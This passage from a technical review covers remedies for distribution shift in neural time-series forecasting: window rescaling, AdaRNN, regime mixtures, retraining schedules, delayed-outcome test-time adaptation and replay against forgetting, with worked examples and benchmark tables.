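Later results show a further weakness in pretrained forecasters, even without imposed drift. Durstewitz and colleagues ran them for 10,000 steps and found that Chronos and similar models ended in a constant value or a simple cycle. Zhang and Gilpin had found that the larger versions of Chronos preserved the overall shape of chaotic motion, but in forecasts of only 300 steps. The two findings are compatible, because a model that copies a stretch of the series keeps the right shape for a while, but repeating the copy produces a cycle.

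In the 2026 comparison, DynaMix was the only pretrained model that kept the right long-run behaviour. Two of the position paper's authors had developed it, and it was trained on only 34 simulated systems. Panda, which was also pretrained on simulated systems but optimised for short-term accuracy, failed in the long run. The training objective may therefore matter as much as the data, although the two models differ in other ways too.

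Durstewitz and colleagues propose that pretraining data also include simulated systems that pass through tipping points. As with training an LSTM on hundreds of catchments, this can help only if some of the training systems change the way the target system will.

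## Rescaling inputs, modelling regimes and retraining

When the early record contains no sign of a coming change, modellers rely on general-purpose methods, such as rescaling each input window so that a later regime looks like an earlier one, building a model that represents several regimes, or updating the network as new data arrive. Each method helps with only some kinds of change, and some can make a forecast worse.

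### Rescaling each window by its own statistics

Ordinary standardisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the training period, so a later shift in level pushes every input away from the values the network was trained on. Reversible instance normalisation, which Taesung Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the statistics of each input window instead:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of the window $x$.
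2. Rescale the window to $\tilde{x} = (x - \mu_x)/\sigma_x$.
3. Run the network on $\tilde{x}$ to get a rescaled forecast $\hat{z}$.
4. Undo the rescaling: $\hat{y} = \sigma_x \hat{z} + \mu_x$.

The original version also multiplies the rescaled window by a learned constant and adds another, then reverses both after the forecast.

Suppose a sensor repeats the cycle 8, 10, 12, 10 throughout training. The window 8, 10, 12 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the network receives −1, 0, 1. The correct output is 0, which step 4 turns into 10. Later the level rises by 50 and the window becomes 58, 60, 62. The network again receives −1, 0, 1 and returns 0, which step 4 turns into 60, the correct value. If the inputs had been scaled with the training mean and standard deviation (10 and 1.4), they would have been about 34, 35 and 37, whereas the largest training input was about 1.4.

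The method works the same way whatever caused the level to change, so it can correct for a new input range and for some changes in the process itself. However, the window must contain the new level. If a series jumps by 10 units and only 24 of the 96 values in the window come from after the jump, the window mean rises by just 2.5, and the network has to account for the other 7.5 units.

Step 4 also needs past values of the target. A network that simulates river flow receives no past flow values, so there is no mean flow to add back. Rescaling only the rain would be harmful, because it would hide whether the past six months were wet or dry.

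### When the absolute level matters

A wind turbine with a maximum output of 2 megawatts might produce 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 megawatts in one window, followed by 1.2. In another window it might produce 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, followed by 2.0 again because it has reached its limit. Rescaling turns both windows into −1, 0, 1, so the network must return the same number for both. The correct rescaled outputs are 2 and 1, and the single prediction with the smallest squared error is 1.5. Converting that prediction back to megawatts gives forecasts of 1.1 and 2.1, and the second exceeds the turbine's limit.

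Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example of a signal that saturates. A catchment with nearly saturated soil poses the same difficulty, because runoff from the next storm depends on how much water the soil already holds. The modeller could supply $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ as extra inputs, but after a large shift these would lie outside their own training range, which is the problem the rescaling was meant to solve. Berthelier and colleagues consider how to restore this information in any architecture an open question.

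### Which parts of the method help

Their study distinguishes three kinds of shift. In a temporal shift, later inputs differ from earlier ones. In a spatial shift, series from different places or customers differ. In a conditional shift, similar input windows lead to different futures. The first two are covariate shift, and the third is concept drift.

Berthelier and colleagues tested which of these the method handles by applying it to PatchTST, a transformer that processes a series in short segments, and removing the method's components one at a time. The table gives the MSE for forecasting 24 steps from the previous 168. Both the test dates and the test customers or sensors were absent from training. Errors are comparable only within a row.

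| Data | Training-period statistics | Window statistics, loss in original units | Window statistics, loss in rescaled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

The 40-fold gain on electricity reflects differences between customers as well as the passage of time. For customers in the training set, the error on later dates fell about fourfold, from 20.56 to 4.91. Training on the rescaled loss probably helped because it gives small and large customers the same weight, as Berthelier and colleagues suggest.

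Rescaling by the window raised the error on road traffic by 12%, and by 18% for forecasts of 504 steps. The traffic series differed little between periods and sensors, and rescaling made the training and test windows less alike. Rescaling may therefore reduce accuracy when later data resemble earlier data.

The learned constants made practically no difference. They could help if the mean of the values to be forecast, $\mu_y$, always differed from the window's mean, $\mu_x$, by the same number of window standard deviations, $(\mu_y - \mu_x)/\sigma_x$, but in the real series this number kept changing. A modified method with separate output constants for groups of series cut the error by 15% on artificial data in which the number was fixed, but it did not work on real data. Berthelier and colleagues conclude that the window statistics and rescaled loss are worth keeping, the learned constants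 are unnecessary, and the method does not solve conditional shift.

Results for a recurrent network on physical data are less favourable. In *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*, Hu, Gauthier and Naima (2026) forecast the output of 134 wind turbines with a network that combines GRUs with a map of which turbines are neighbours. They trained it on the first 70% of a two-year record and tested it on the last 20%.

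| Steps ahead | MAE, no window rescaling | MAE, reversible instance normalisation | MAE, spatial variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 60.9 |
| 6 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| 12 | 126.8 | 127.9 | 125.0 |

Instance normalisation changed the MAE by about 1% in either direction and raised the root-mean-square error at all three horizons. On traffic flow in San Diego, it raised the 12-step MAE from 48.7 to 58.1.

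The spatial variant uses neighbouring sites when it transforms each series, to preserve differences between sites. It also sets a minimum for the divisor, because an almost constant series has a standard deviation near zero and dividing by it magnifies tiny fluctuations. Its gain on the wind farm was 1.5 to 2.7%. Hu and colleagues cite a gain of 7.7% for another network, but the errors they tabulate for it, 56.03 and 54.86, give a gain of about 2%.

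### Making periods look alike inside the network

An earlier method for recurrent networks rescales nothing and instead changes the training loss. Du, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRNN*, assume that the input distribution changes over time but the relation of output to input does not. Their algorithm cuts the training record into ten equal parts, then groups these into between two and ten consecutive periods that differ from one another as much as possible. Next it trains a GRU on

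$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{t}\alpha_{ij}^{t}\, d(h_i^t, h_j^t)$$

The first term is the prediction error averaged over the $K$ periods. The second penalises the distance $d$ between the distributions of the hidden states in periods $i$ and $j$ at each step $t$ of the window, with learned weights $\alpha$. The penalty is meant to make the hidden state capture what the periods have in common, which should carry over to a later period.

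On air quality at four stations in Beijing, AdaRNN cut the GRU's root-mean-square error by 33% to 65%. A GRU that matched only the final hidden state achieved much of this gain, and AdaRNN's error was 10% to 27% below that GRU's. On one household's electricity use, AdaRNN's error was 0.077, compared with 0.093 for the plain GRU and 0.080 for a method based on decision trees.

The penalty can make predictions for physical series too similar across periods. The network predicts flow from its last hidden state alone, so if that state had exactly the same distribution in wet and dry periods, the network would predict high flows as often in a drought as in a wet decade. In practice $\lambda$ limits the matching, and the right amount of matching depends on how much the distribution of the output changes. The method also cannot follow concept drift, because it assumes there is none.

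### Models that represent several regimes

A model can also represent regimes separately and estimate which one applies, instead of making them look alike. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) does this for forecast uncertainty. It keeps a single forecast of the mean and uses regimes to describe the errors around it. These errors may be small and regular in one regime and large with occasional extremes in another.

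A neural network first summarises the past window. A component called the gate then uses stick-breaking to give each candidate regime a weight for each step of the forecast. The first regime gets a fraction of a total weight of 1, the second gets a fraction of what is left, and the last gets the remainder. With three candidates, fractions of 0.6 and 0.5 give weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Candidates with almost no weight drop out, so the modeller sets only a maximum number of regimes. The weights can also change with lead time, so a short disturbance can dominate the next few steps and a calmer regime the later ones.

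The forecast distribution for a value $y$ is then

$$p(y) = \sum_r \pi_r\, \mathrm{StudentT}(y;\ \mu + \delta,\ \sigma_r,\ \nu_r)$$

averaged over the uncertainty in $\delta$. Here $\pi_r$ is the weight of regime $r$, $\mu$ is the shared mean forecast, and $\sigma_r$ and $\nu_r$ set the size of the errors in that regime and how often extremes occur. The correction $\delta$ comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an error from the errors in similar situations. Two situations inform each other only to the extent that the gate assigns both to the same regime.

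The model learns the regimes without labels. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the observed values, and regimes emerge as groups of situations with similar errors. In weekly illness data, one regime with frequent extremes became active during outbreaks.

The main score is the negative log predictive density (NLPD), the average of $-\log p(y)$ at the observed values. Lower is better, and the score penalises overconfidence heavily. If a Gaussian forecast misses by 1, its NLPD is 1.4 when the stated standard deviation is 1, but 5.3 when it is 0.3.

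Across ten datasets and three networks for summarising the past, Wood and colleagues report an average NLPD improvement of 20.3% over a single Student-t distribution whose parameters change with the inputs. That percentage is hard to interpret because NLPD has no natural zero, and changing the target's units adds a constant to every score, which changes the percentage. One dataset improved by 102% and accounts for half of the average. Without it, the average is 11%. MSE improved by 4.7% on average.

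Simpler outputs sometimes did better than DeRegiME's. With PatchTST as the summarising network, the single Student-t distribution had a slightly lower NLPD on three datasets, including weather and the ETTh1 electricity transformer benchmark. On road traffic, a model that predicts quantiles directly had an MSE of 0.031, compared with 0.060 for DeRegiME. With another summarising network, DeRegiME's MSE was on average 1.7% higher than the single distribution's.

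None of the three networks is recurrent, although the same output could be attached to an LSTM. The approach suits noise that changes between recurring regimes. The gate can only choose among error patterns learned in training, none of which would suit an unprecedented drought. The regimes differ mainly in their errors, so the shared mean forecast would have to capture any change in how flow responds to rain.

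### Updating the network as data arrive

Modellers can also change the weights after deployment. *When to Retrain* (2026) treats when to fully retrain a model and how it behaves between retrainings as separate choices, because the model can either stay frozen between retrainings or adjust after every observation.

| Method | What changes | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | All weights, from a fresh start | The whole record or a recent part |
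| Warm-start updating | All weights, from their current values | New data, often mixed with old |
| Online updating | All or some weights, after each new observation or batch | The latest data |
| Test-time adaptation | A small corrector attached to a frozen network | Recent forecasts and their outcomes |

All four methods can correct for covariate shift and concept drift, but only after the new regime has produced data, so they cannot help with the first record flood.

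How much updating helps depends on how quickly the old fit becomes outdated. Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, predicted how far the magnet coils of the DIII-D tokamak bend during a shot. They trained a convolutional network on shots numbered up to about 150,000 and tested it on the next 10,000 shot numbers. The frozen network had an MAE of 0.119. An identical network that kept training after every shot had an MAE of 0.024, close to its accuracy on data from the training period. The bending depends partly on slipping between coil turns and on thermal expansion, which are not among the network's inputs, so a change in either may explain why updating helped so much. The comparison does not include a periodically retrained network, which might have done nearly as well.

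Networks trained on river data seem to lose accuracy more slowly. In *EvoBench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained eight kinds of model from scratch in each of five rounds, using the years before a five-year test window that moved from 2016–2020 to 2020–2024. Over 162 US catchments, the median NSE averaged 0.679 for the LSTM, 0.667 for the GRU and 0.412 for DLinear, a linear model that treats trend and remainder separately. The LSTM's score varied by less than 0.02 between rounds. In a separate test, an LSTM trained only up to 2010 scored 0.674 on 2011–2022. The test years differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the older network had lost much accuracy.

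Sun and colleagues also tried carrying each network's weights over from round to round and giving it only 20% of the usual training. The LSTM scored 0.690, against 0.680 when trained afresh, and the GRU scored 0.679 against 0.668. These runs also emphasised low flows and types of catchment with poor results in the previous round, so the gains cannot be attributed to the carried-over weights alone. The gains are about the size of the variation between training runs, which suggests that the shorter training matched full retraining for the recurrent networks. A small transformer did worse with the shorter training, falling from 0.503 to 0.484.

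Frequent retraining is often unnecessary outside physics too. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that models trained on many series at once kept a stable accuracy when retrained much less often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports the same pattern and computing savings of up to 75%. Retail sales are a poor guide to how a turbine wears, but both results are a reason to measure the benefit of retraining before scheduling it.

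### Following the change without following the noise

A short memory follows a change quickly but also follows random errors. Suppose that a modeller estimates a drifting level by averaging the last $n$ observations, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, while the level moves by $v$ per step. The average lags by about $n/2$ steps, so its mean squared error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{v^2 n^2}{4}$$

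which is smallest at $n = (2\sigma^2/v^2)^{1/3}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a drift of 0.01 per step, the best memory is 27 observations and the error is 0.055. Averaging only 5 observations gives an error of 0.20, nearly all of it noise, and averaging 200 gives about 1.0, nearly all of it lag. If the drift is ten times faster, the best memory shrinks to about 6.

No single length of training history suits both slow wear and a sudden repair. Rajput and colleagues therefore updated five copies of their network, each on a different number of recent shots (1, 5, 20, 40 or 200). Averaging all five lowered the MAE by 6% compared with the best single copy, and weighting each by its estimated certainty lowered it by 10%.

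A drift alarm is another way to avoid needless updates. Hallak and Kem (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, set one for each of 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. The threshold is the median forecast error in the early period plus about one standard deviation, and a station raises an alarm only after several consecutive forecasts exceed it. If the errors were normal and nothing had changed, about 16% of forecasts would exceed the threshold. Three in a row would be rare if forecasts were also independent. False alarms are more likely than this because neighbouring forecasts overlap and tend to fail together, and because the threshold comes from errors on the training data, which are usually lower than errors on new data.

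### Outcomes that arrive late

Test-time adaptation is subject to a delay because a forecast for the next 24 hours cannot be fully scored until those hours have passed. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds a correction to the frozen network's output to get the adapted forecast, and updates the corrector only once the outcomes are known.

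Delay can turn a useful correction into a harmful one. Suppose a frozen network always forecasts 0 while the true value alternates daily between +1 and −1. Its MSE is 1. A corrector that adds the network's error from the previous day forecasts +1 when the truth is −1 and −1 when the truth is +1, so every error has magnitude 2 and the MSE is 4.

*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) reports that some published evaluations let the corrector use a forecast's outcomes one step after the forecast, before most of them have happened. Enforcing the true delay raised the MSE of a simple corrector on the ETTh2 electricity transformer benchmark by 83% to 110%.

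They then ran four published adapters on the same frozen transformer, with 24-step forecasts and correct delays. They compared these with a linear forecaster that they fitted continually to recent data and mixed with the frozen transformer according to recent errors. The table shows the MSE on three of the five benchmarks.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
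| Frozen network | 1.52 | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| Best published adapter | 0.62 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| Worst published adapter | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| Linear forecaster mixed with frozen network | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.61 |

All four adapters helped on ETTm1, though one only slightly, and none beat the linear mixture. On ETTh2 no published adapter improved on the frozen network, and persistence beat them all. The linear mixture's small lead over persistence there was not statistically significant. When outcomes were delayed by a further 72 steps, the worst adapter's error on ETTh2 rose to 2.13, while the linear mixture reverted to the frozen network and ended with an error of 1.33.

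How the frozen network was trained mattered more than any adapter. The same architecture had an MSE of 6.80 on ETTh2 with one training procedure and 1.37 with another. The audit contains no recurrent network, but the delay applies to any forecaster, and an LSTM can be paired with a linear corrector just as easily. *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) uses such a pair. A seldom-retrained LSTM transforms a set of 51 forecasts, and a linear regression, refitted on up to 5,000 recent observations, turns the LSTM's output into quantiles for each hour of the next day.

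Some outcomes never arrive. Nearly all the gas turbines that Potts and colleagues studied lacked NOx measurements, so no update was possible for them.

### Old regimes that return

A network that adapts fully to a drought may predict poorly when the rain returns. In the example $y = ax$, a model updated only on recent data would move from $x$ to $2x$ after $a$ rises from 1 to 2. If $a$ later returns to 1, the model's error is as large as it was at the first change until it adapts again. Researchers call this loss of earlier skill catastrophic forgetting.

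The usual way to limit forgetting is to replay old data during updates. Hallak and Kem store a fixed set of representative samples from the early period, along with the 300 most recent samples, and draw 80% of the replayed data from the early set. Their method had the best score for all nine combinations of target and forecast length, about 11% better than the strongest alternative. The score reflects both retained accuracy on the early period and accuracy on new data, so it does not measure forecasting in the current regime alone.

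Replay reduces accuracy if the inputs do not reveal which regime applies. When old and new data count equally, the best fit in the example is again a compromise that is wrong in both regimes. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) reports a related result for 95 power entities. A baseline's error rose from 0.041 to 0.142 between the initial phase and the test, and versions that forgot more of the early data forecast power better than versions that replayed it. Old data are worth keeping when the early regime is likely to return and the inputs can identify it, as they can for a wet winter. After a permanent change, such as a new turbine blade or a recalibrated gauge, old data mostly make the network's forecasts worse.

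### Matching the remedy to the change

The table lists these remedies alongside more specialised ones, such as hybrid models, mass-conserving LSTMs and weighted losses. Several changes can occur together, so a river entering drought may need remedies from more than one row.

| Kind of change | Telltale sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast series moves to a new level or scale | Errors mostly have the same sign, and persistence beats the network | Instance normalisation, unless the absolute level matters physically |
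| Inputs or outputs go beyond the training range | Predictions flatten near a fixed maximum as inputs grow | Training on more varied sites, or a hybrid model |
| The response changes with a measurable driver | Errors rise and fall with that driver | The driver as an input, if it varied during training |
| The response changes for an unmeasured reason | One flexible model fits each period well but not both together | Recent outputs as inputs, retraining, or a linear corrector |
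| An input only stood in for the true cause | Test scores stay high, but the response to that input alone is implausible | The true cause as an input, or a mass-conserving LSTM with a limit on evaporation |
| The noise changes between recurring regimes | Average errors stay near zero, but prediction intervals are too narrow or too wide | A regime mixture, or a variance that depends on the inputs |
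| Targets have unequal noise | One target dominates the training loss | Loss weights based on each target's noise |
| An earlier regime returns | Errors jump after the network has adapted to something else | Old data in each update, with inputs that identify the regime |
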